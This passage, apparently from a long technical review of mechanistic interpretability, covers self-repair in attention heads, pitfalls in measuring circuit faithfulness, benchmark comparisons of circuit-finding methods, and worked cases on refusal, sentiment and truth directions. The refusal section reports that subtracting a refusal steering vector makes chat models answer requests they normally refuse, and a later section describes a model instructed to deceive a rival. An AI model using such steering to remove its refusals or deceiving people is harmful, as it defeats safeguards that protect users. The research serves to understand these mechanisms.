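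where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head's direct effect falls by 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied enormously between tokens. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the original effect, and the correct token's logit rose after the removal.

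A few neurons often did much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one late head restored at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. These neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for a particular head's repair on more than 16 per cent of the tokens studied. Averaging over prompts would therefore understate these neurons' importance on the prompts where they act.

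### Repair through normalisation

Even a head with no later components can appear to undergo self-repair. Removing a head's output usually shortens the final residual stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation scales before and after the removal, Rushing and Nanda show that

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

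Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.3 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21 because the 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the fall in the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda measured this compensation on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. It averaged around 30 per cent of the head's direct effect across many layers. They limited each token's share to between 0 and 100 per cent before averaging, and they treat the result as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30 per cent as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

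The problem should usually be smaller for a logit difference, because the first term is proportional to the measured quantity. With a logit difference of 3 instead of a logit of 15, the same change in scale adds only 0.06, and the measured fall is 0.45. The change in scale also depends on how the head is removed. Replacing one Pythia-160M head's activation with one from other text lowered the scale on 91 per cent of these tokens, while replacing it with zeros lowered the scale on all of them.

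### Separating the loss from the compensation

To measure how much other components compensate for a reader that acts directly on the logits, one can undo its reading three times, letting more of the model respond each time. The numbers below continue the sentiment head example.

| What can respond | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.0 |
| Only the final normalisation | −0.9 |
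| Everything after the head | −0.2 |

The first row is the lost direct effect. Normalisation compensates for 0.1 of it, and later components compensate for 0.7. Comparing the later components' direct effects before and after the removal identifies which ones responded.

To test a reader that works through other components, as head A does in the toy network, we have to freeze only the components that may compensate instead of freezing everything.

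Vaidyanathan and colleagues justify this with an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without her throw, so her throw seems to make no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits, the bottle breaks only if Suzy throws. Since researchers rarely know which components act as backups, as Billy does here, the method averages over random sets of frozen components. As described earlier, this ranked the main name-copying heads of GPT-2 small above their backups again. Freezing did not always help, however. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues used it to train an automatic search for circuits, freezing every eligible component made the circuits worse on all three of their measures in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it made the circuits more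 specific to their task but less faithful.

Backup components can read the same information as the main ones without using it. Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads in the indirect object task the residual stream that the name-copying heads normally read, and the backups began to copy names, possibly because the main heads normally write a signal that the task is done. If so, a backup may have a $\Delta_c$ near zero in the base run because that signal keeps it inactive. Recomputing $\Delta_c$ after removing the main readers would reveal the backup.

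However, not every head labeled "backup" acts as one. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name-copying heads had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. But removing the main heads raised the effect of head 10.2 from 0.05 to 0.31, and that of head 11.2 from −0.36 (harming the answer) to 0.24 (helping it).

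A small removal effect is therefore a poor reason to drop a component from the list if its effect is large when possible backups are frozen. But a large effect with backups frozen does not prove that the model would fail without the component. Rushing and Nanda think repair poses a limited danger to circuit searches, since it is usually partial and a few components matter far more than the rest. This is reasonable for the strongest readers, but components near the cut-off can easily be wrongly included or left out. Rushing and Nanda recommend replacing activations with ones from real text instead of zeros, freezing the normalisation, or patching paths instead of whole components.

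### How fragile the results are

An average score can hide systematic failures. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies that found such problems. In one, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for inputs on which published circuits did worst and found that the indirect object circuit fails systematically on certain types of input, including ordinary sentences. Shi and colleagues (2024) turned the requirements for a circuit into formal hypothesis tests, and many published circuits failed strict versions of the tests for sufficiency and necessity.

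Some very low scores on single prompts come from the formula, though, which divides the circuit's effect by the full model's. Suppose the full model's effect is 4 on one prompt and the circuit's is 3.6, while on another prompt the effects are 0.1 and −0.1. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 on the first prompt and −1 on the second, so the average is −0.05. Dividing the summed effects instead gives 3.5/4.1, or 0.85. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that failures on prompts with a small total effect are not major defects in the circuit. A worst-case test should therefore report the size of the error in logits, or use only prompts on which the full model shows a clear effect.

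The components on the list can also vary while the computation stays the same. As reported earlier, Méloux and colleagues found that the scores of GPT-2's connections differed greatly between prompts. In separate work on toy models small enough to check every candidate explanation, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found several different circuits that met the usual criteria equally well.

Makou and colleagues found similar ambiguity in language models. They used a copying task in which the model continues a repeated sequence of tokens, and searched for circuits separately with common and rare tokens. They found 75 circuits in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits had different edges, but a circuit found with one group of tokens generally worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the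 circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same group of tokens gave different edges, so they recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that most runs select.

They also found that a common shortcut makes circuits look much better than they are. Many evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a selected component instead of only the selected connections, which raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The shortcut is especially unsuitable for testing whether a component reads a feature directly, because it restores connections claimed to be unimportant.

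A more basic objection, raised by Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, is that replacing everything outside a circuit gives the components inside it unusual inputs. Testing a smaller circuit means replacing more of the model, so a search for small, high-scoring circuits can favour components that happen to work well with the replacement signals over components that the intact model uses.

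In the toy network, changing the replacement value can more than double a list's faithfulness. The list of B and the output has a faithfulness of 0.2 when both receive $x=1$ and A, the only unlisted reader, receives $x=0$. If A instead receives the average coordinate, 0.5, it writes 1 and brings B to its threshold. The output is then 1.5, compared with 0.75 when all three readers receive the average, so faithfulness rises to (1.5 − 0.75)/(2.5 − 0.75) = 0.43.

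Geng and colleagues compared circuits of equal size in two ways. On 100 prompts, they measured how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the model's, a common faithfulness score. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model or, for one task, a valid answer. Among circuits that four automatic methods found, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave worse answers in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs.

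Some disagreement is inevitable because the two measures assess different things, but the choice of what replaces the rest of the model in both tests matters more. Geng and colleagues also made altered versions of a published circuit that compares years. When the replacement was activations from other prompts, the less accurate version scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4 per cent of pairs, and in those pairs it was on average only 1.2 percentage points less accurate. With zeros, this happened in 53.4 per cent of pairs, and the average gap was 25.5 points. Restoring some of the intact model's signals reversed 96 of 100 selected errors, which is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to the problem. Because these errors were selected, they can't be used to estimate how often altered inputs are the main cause.

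This problem should be smaller in tests of a feature direction. Unlisted readers keep the old coordinate but otherwise receive the same inputs as in the base run, so most of the model still works normally.

### How the methods rank on benchmarks

*MIB* compares methods on twelve combinations of models and tasks, using two summaries of faithfulness across circuit sizes. CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to use a known circuit for the indirect object task. For this model, the score is the probability that a method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it, and guessing gives 0.5.

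The last row of the table comes from a competition based on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition. The ensemble in that row averages the scores of three kinds of EAP with those from a learned selection of edges. The middle columns are for the indirect object task.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen2.5-0.5B | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Known circuit |
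|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 | – |

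In the original comparison, EAP-IG with blended inputs was the best method on average. Exact patching did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because it was run on fewer prompts to save compute, and because the effects of single edges may not predict the effect of a group. Another entry in the competition discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the training data. It had some of the lowest CMD values, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

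MAttr, a newer method introduced in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), has since taken first place. It learns to rank components by repeatedly keeping a random number of the top-ranked ones and adjusting the ranking to preserve the model's answer. Its average CPR on the private test set was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

But a CPR of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the correct answer far more strongly than the model does, so they don't closely match its behaviour. Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead measured how far MAttr's published circuits were from the full model. The sum of 1 − CMD over the twelve combinations was 1.0 for MAttr and 9.1 for their own method, out of a possible 12. MAttr still recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits.

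The benchmark's two summary scores, CPR and CMD, have other weaknesses. Arora and colleagues note that large circuits dominate CPR, and that even a random ordering scores about 0.25 because faithfulness has to reach 1 when the circuit contains the whole model. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding components that work against the answer. For a short list of readers, faithfulness and removal effects at small circuit sizes are more relevant than either score.

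Exact patching, which patches one head at a time, does well on that kind of measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings of attention heads on fifteen combinations of models and tasks, giving more weight to small circuits. With one setting per model, their method scored 0.65 for removal effects, compared with 0.64 for exact patching. Both scored 0.59 for faithfulness. The main advantage of their method was speed on the largest model, where it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task and exact patching took 97.

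Benchmarks with known circuits may be too easy because their components often don't interact. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers compiled from written programs. In 99 of them, no component's effect depended on the state of the others, so these 99 cannot test whether a method handles backups or thresholds. Circuits from real models have such interactions, but their descriptions are less certain. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a Pythia-160M head that earlier work had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token in only 42 per cent of cases.

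## Worked cases: refusal, sentiment and truth directions

Researchers have traced a refusal direction and a sentiment direction through whole language models. In the refusal study, they removed direct and indirect reading of the direction separately. Researchers have barely begun to look for the components that read truth directions.

### The route of a refusal vector

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, investigated how adding a refusal direction to the residual stream changes a chat model's behaviour. They computed the direction as a difference of means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model answer requests it would normally refuse. They steered at every token in one layer of each model (layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of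 Qwen 3 8B).

The steered run was the source run and the unsteered run was the base run. Both used the same text, so every difference between them came from the steering vector.

Most patching experiments measure a single prediction, but a refusal is many tokens long. Cheng and colleagues therefore fed the same response into the steered and unsteered runs and treated each position as a separate test. At each position, they measured the logit difference between the steered run's top next token and the unsteered run's, skipping positions where the two tokens were the same. They scored every edge with EAP-IG, averaging the gradients over ten steps from no steering to full strength.

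| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges after the vector enters | 8,790 | 124,441 | 195,865 |
| Edges needed for a faithfulness of 0.85 | 900 (10%) | 13,500 (11%) | 16,100 (8%) |
| Top edges examined | 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Top edges into queries or keys | 0% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Top edges into values | 16.0% | 31.9% | 24.0% |
| Top edges into MLPs | 50.0% | 52.8% | 56.0% |
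| Top edges into the unembedding | 34.0% | 7.8% | 14.2% |

The edges left out of these circuits had almost no effect by themselves, and random circuits of twice the size had a faithfulness below 0.1. The vector therefore works through a limited part of each model, but 16,100 edges are too many to serve as a short list of readers.

An edge represents direct reading only if it starts where the vector enters the stream, and most of these edges connect one later component to another. Gemma has 188 possible direct edges, one to each later query, key and value input, one to each MLP and one to the unembedding. Its circuit contains about 71 of them, or 38 per cent, compared with only 10 per cent of all edges. These direct edges make up 7.9 per cent of the circuit. In the other two models, the circuit contains about 60 per cent of the possible direct edges. Many components therefore seem to read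 the vector directly.

Very few of the top edges enter queries or keys, although 69 to 81 per cent of all edges do. In the complete circuits, the share of edges entering queries or keys is about 10 per cent in Gemma and 44 per cent in the other two models. Gradient scores can miss queries and keys when attention is saturated, so these figures alone would be weak evidence that attention doesn't matter.

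Cheng and colleagues also trained two other refusal vectors each for Gemma and Llama. Each model's three vectors pointed in different directions, with cosines between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet a small circuit for one vector typically shared at least 90 per cent of its edges with a larger circuit for another, and a circuit found with one vector preserved most of the effect of the others. This overlap does not establish that the same components read all three vectors directly, because most edges in a circuit connect later components. Different components could read each vector and then send their outputs through the same later components.

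### Direct and cumulative reading of refusal

To measure reading more directly, Cheng and colleagues removed parts of the vector's influence while the model wrote complete responses, and recorded how often it answered a request instead of refusing. The losses below are in percentage points and are averaged over the three models and over steering towards and away from refusal.

| Change to the steered run | Reading removed | Average loss | Range |
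|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze all attention weights at their unsteered values | Direct and indirect, through queries and keys | 8.83 | 3–15 |
| Freeze all value vectors at their unsteered values | Direct and indirect, through values | 64.00 | 47–96 |
| Subtract the vector from the inputs to the value matrices | Direct only, through values | 47.00 | 17–86 |
| Subtract the vector from the inputs to the MLPs | Direct only, by MLPs | 45.17 | 23–76 |

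With nothing removed, steering changed the rate of answering by 79 to 99 percentage points. Freezing attention therefore reduced the effect by about 10 per cent, and freezing the value vectors reduced it by about 72 per cent.

The second and third rows separate cumulative from direct reading. Freezing the value vectors at their values from an unsteered run removes both the steering vector's contribution and that of anything earlier components computed from it. Subtracting the vector from the value inputs removes only its own contribution, so the heads still receive what earlier heads and MLPs wrote in response to it. Subtraction caused 73.4 per cent of the loss that freezing did, which is good evidence that the value matrices read the refusal vector mostly directly.

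However, 73.4 per cent is not strictly the direct share of the effect. Removing the direct input to the values reduced the whole steering effect by about 53 per cent, and removing the direct input to the MLPs reduced it by about 51 per cent. These reductions add up to more than 100 per cent, even though neither test removed the unembedding's direct input from the vector. The paths must therefore interact, and patching out counts such interactions more than once. Counting refusals also introduces a threshold, since a model whose preference has shifted halfway may still refuse every time.

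The averages also hide large differences between models. When the vector steered the model away from refusal, removing its direct input to the MLPs caused a loss of 23 points in Gemma and 76 in Llama. Only the loss from freezing attention was small in every case.

Freezing attention removes both direct and indirect reading through the queries and keys, so neither matters much for this vector. The way the researchers applied the vector probably contributed to this result. If one adds $\alpha d$ at every position, then what the keys read directly changes the attention score between positions $t$ and $s$ by

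$$\alpha\, x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K d$$

with normalisation and rotary embeddings left out. This is the same for every $s$, so the softmax cancels it. Even a key matrix with a strong response to refusal would hardly change where the head attends. Rotary embeddings and normalisation make the cancellation inexact in these models, but a vector added at only one token would still be a better test of the keys. A query can change attention even when the vector is present everywhere, because its effect on the score depends on what is at position $s$.

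The values have no such problem. Because the attention weights sum to one, the vector's direct contribution to a head's output is

$$\alpha \sum_s A_{ts}\, W_O W_V d = \alpha\, W_O W_V d$$

wherever the head attends. Normalisation changes only its length. Cheng and colleagues call $W_O W_V d$ the head's steering value vector and used the logit lens to interpret it. For one of the trained vectors in Gemma, the lens gave mostly unrelated fragments when they applied it to the vector itself. Applied to what head 16.1 makes of the vector, it gave words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". This calculation covers only the direct path from the head to the logits, and the researchers picked the clearest words by hand from the top 20.

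The study covers one concept and one layer per model, and it hardly examines the MLPs, although they receive about half of the top edges. The removal tests act on all heads or all MLPs at once, so they do not confirm any individual reader. Steering puts the vector at tokens where it would not normally occur. The results explain how an added refusal vector works, but a model that refuses a harmful request without steering may rely on other routes, including attention.

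### Vectors added close to the output

Fewer components can read a vector added in a later layer. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors one layer at a time with reinforcement learning. The vectors improved the answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to mathematics problems.

Only the unembedding can read a vector added after the last layer. In the Qwen model, this vector mainly raised the probability that the answer would begin with "To". Appending "To" to each prompt instead of adding the vector raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama, the last-layer vector made "Step" more likely and had a weaker effect.

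A vector added one layer earlier could still affect one attention layer and one MLP. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points in that layer, which amounts to path patching with an added vector. In Qwen, adding it after the attention layer preserved over half of its benefit, so the vector acted mainly through the MLP and the unembedding. Also adding it to the input of any single query or key made little difference, but adding it to the input of one head's value matrix recovered the rest of the benefit. As in the refusal study, that contribution does not depend on where the head attends.

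The evidence from Llama is less clear. Bypassing attention preserved about 70 per cent of the benefit, and no single head recovered the rest, which suggests that several heads contribute together. A new vector trained for the point just after attention performed as well as the original. This shows that a vector can achieve the same benefit without attention, but not that the original does.

Both studies found little use of queries and keys, but the direct path to the unembedding matters more near the output. The vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained for earlier layers of Qwen changed the final stream in similar directions, with pairwise cosines of at least 0.75. The change made by the last-layer vector had a cosine of only about 0.21 with these. Results from the last layer are therefore a poor guide to how a model processes a vector added in the middle, as in the refusal study.

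### Heads that read sentiment

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a sentiment direction using short invented film reviews. Each review contained an adjective and a verb of the same sentiment, positive or negative, and ended with "This movie is". They recorded the residual stream at the adjective and used five methods to find a direction. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means and logistic regression gave almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The direction from DAS had a cosine similarity of about 0.87 with both.

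They then swapped the coordinate in Pythia-1.4B, using adjectives they had not used to find the direction. The difference of means produced 73.9 per cent of the full change in the logit difference, while DAS produced 109.8 per cent. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite the second figure as an example of a learned direction with an inflated score, since patching the whole stream scores 100 per cent. On real film reviews, the scores fell to 27.5 and 47.0 per cent, so the direction carries over only partly to natural text.

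To find the heads involved, Tigges and colleagues used path patching in GPT-2 small, working backwards from the logits. They found nine:

| Heads | Position they write to | Words they attend to |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4, 7.1, 7.5 | Last "movie" | Adjective and verb |
| 10.1, 10.4, 11.9 | Final token | Adjective and verb |
| 9.2 | Final token | Adjective and last "movie" |
| 8.5, 9.10 | Final token | Last "movie" |

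The heads in the first row collect sentiment at the neutral word "movie". Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation. Heads 8.5 and 9.10 then read the summary, so they depend on the adjective's sentiment only indirectly. Screening the weights could not reveal that the dependence is indirect. Head 9.2 attends to both the adjective and "movie", so measuring what it reads from each requires patching its input at the two positions separately.

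This path patching sent whole head outputs. In a separate test, the researchers patched the circuit at the adjective and verb along the sentiment direction alone. This flipped 58.3 per cent of answers and lowered the logit difference by 54.8 per cent, compared with 97 per cent and 75 per cent when they patched all directions at those words. The sentiment direction therefore carries most of what the circuit takes from the two words. Further patching suggested that the circuit does not rely on anything other components write at those words, which makes it more likely that the circuit reads the direction there directly. But neither test measured how strongly each head reads the direction.

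### Punctuation and frozen attention

In longer texts, sentiment can pass through several neutral tokens. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8B stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, followed by an invitation and the words "Jack feels very". The model had to choose between "excited" and "nervous". The heads with the greatest direct effect on the answer attended mainly to the repeated name and to "feels". Earlier in the computation, other heads and some of the same ones carried information to those tokens from the comma after "Jack loves parties". A head at the end of this chain can respond to Jack's preference without reading from the word "loves".

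To measure how much the model relies on the commas, the researchers froze all attention weights and patched only the heads' value vectors. Otherwise, the patch could have reduced the model's attention to the commas, and the test would have understated their importance.

| Value vectors patched | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The whole phrases, including the commas | −75% |
| The phrases without the commas | −38% |
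| The commas alone | −37% |

So about half the effect came through the commas. The two parts add up exactly to the total, which is more likely when attention is frozen. But freezing attention also hides any heads that read sentiment through their queries or keys.

The summaries become more important as more text follows each preference. With no extra text, patching the full stops changed the logit difference 0.29 times as much as patching the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens added after each preference, the ratio was 1.15. A test that patches only the emotional words could therefore find fewer of the components that read sentiment in a long text than in a short one.

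Tigges and colleagues also tested real film reviews that contained commas and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the sentiment direction from every token in every layer lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent and the logit difference by 71 per cent. Removing it only from the commas lowered both by 18 per cent. The researchers conclude that nearly half of the direction's effect passes through commas, which is true for accuracy, but the share is only about a quarter for the logit difference.

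A second test replaced the whole vector at each comma with the average for commas. Accuracy fell by 19 per cent and the logit difference by 17 per cent, almost exactly as much as when only the sentiment direction was removed. So nearly all the information at the commas that matters for this task seems to lie along that direction. It is less clear which components read it, because the researchers studied attention heads and left the MLPs largely unexplored.

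### What truth directions do to the output

Marks and Tegmark patched the ends of statements and found that truth information also gathers at punctuation, but their experiment did not identify the components that read it.

Most later experiments also measure only total effects. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that steering along a direction for correct answers changed outputs by 9.1 percentage points between the lowest and highest steering strengths, while a random direction changed them by −0.8 points. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), most directions fitted to one subject area made the model favour correct answers more, but a direction shared across areas made it favour them less. Some later component must respond to these directions, but neither experiment identifies which.

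A direction can also decode the truth perfectly and still have little effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which a model knows a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained one probe only on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the required answer always match, and another on conversations with both allies and rivals. In the final layer of Gemma-2-9B, the second probe ranked every rival trial with a true bit of 1 above every rival trial with a true bit of 0, including trials in which the model lied.

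Jayabahu then added each probe's direction at different strengths in layer 32 of 42, in a version of the model instructed to deceive rivals, and measured how often the model told a rival the truth when the bit was 1. This rate ranged from 0.161 to 0.929 with the direction from the ally-only probe, but only from 0.365 to 0.524 with the direction that decoded the truth better.

One possible reason is that the ally-only direction is closer to the answer the model is about to give, which later components have to read. But adding the same vector on every trial pushes the model towards one answer, whatever the true bit is. Jayabahu therefore notes that the experiment cannot distinguish a general bias from use of the truth.

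The difference between the two directions also depends on the layer and the length of the added vector. At layers 8 and 16, the directions were almost identical and had similar effects. At layer 24, both controlled the answer completely once the added vector was about as long as the residual stream vector. At layer 40, neither had much effect. The weak effect of the perfectly decoding direction at layer 32 therefore does not hold at every layer.

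Removing the direction left the answers unchanged. This did not settle whether the model uses the direction, because a newly trained probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the information was still available to later components. Replacing the whole residual stream vector flipped every answer, so something later in the model must read that position, though it may read the required answer or the listener's role instead of the truth.

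### The search for readers of truth

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give a reason to expect such readers. They trained a one-layer toy transformer on text where true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so knowing whether the text so far is true helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts and only later separated true from false along a linear direction, which lowered its loss further. The direction helps the toy model only if some component uses it, but this doesn't show which components do so in a large model.

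More is known about the components that write truth directions. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, compared fourteen small models at the layer where a single direction best separated true from false statements. Attention contributed more to the separation at that layer than the MLP did, and one layer later the MLP wrote against the direction. That MLP may have read the direction first, as the erasing heads in gelu-4l did, but the opposite sign of its output does not prove this on its own.

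Two studies identify heads that handle truth values, though neither starts from a direction in the residual stream. *A Implies B* (2024) used logic problems that state which variables are true. Patching the keys after swapping these truth values showed that only one group of four heads in layer 16 relied on the stated values. The heads that decide the answer did not rely on them directly. *Benchmarking and Understanding Compositional Relational Reasoning of LLMs* (2024) describes heads in Vicuna models whose activity distinguishes true from false statements. Interventions on these heads suggest that the models use them to judge statements. Either group might read a truth direction, but testing this would require patching that direction into the heads' inputs.

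The closest study of components that read a feature concerns a direction for the answer a model has already given, not for truth. When a model answers "Yes" or "No" to one question, that answer affects its reply to a different question about the same thing. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this effect in 22 models by setting the first answer to "Yes" in one run and "No" in the other, so that the runs differed only in that token. The difference between the residual stream vectors at that token gives a direction. Removing an averaged version of this direction from a band of layers left at most 17 per cent of the effect in any model.

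Armstrong also found where the model reads this information. Patching the stream at the answer token affects the second reply only if later tokens have not yet read the information from it, so the patch loses its effect at the layers where heads read the answer token. In the Qwen models, the effect dropped steeply after 35 to 65 per cent of the layers. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral models, it began to fall after 15 to 30 per cent and declined gradually. This method narrows down the layers but does not show whether the heads read the direction itself or something an MLP at the same token computed from it.

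In the three smallest instruction-tuned models, the ten highest-scoring heads accounted for the whole effect, but in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, the top ten accounted for only 28 to 40 per cent. For one Qwen model, changing just the system prompt reversed the sign of the heads' contributions. A list of heads that read a direction in a small model or under a single prompt format may therefore be wrong for another model or format, even if the direction works in both.

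A search of preprints found no study that patches paths from a truth direction to individual components, though one may exist. Marks and Tegmark's prompts about cities would suit such a test. One could swap the truth coordinate at the statement's full stop and send the change to the keys or values of one later head at a time. Comparing each head's $\Delta_c$ with its response to an ordinary swap would show whether the head reads the truth direction itself or depends on what MLPs at the full stop computed from it.
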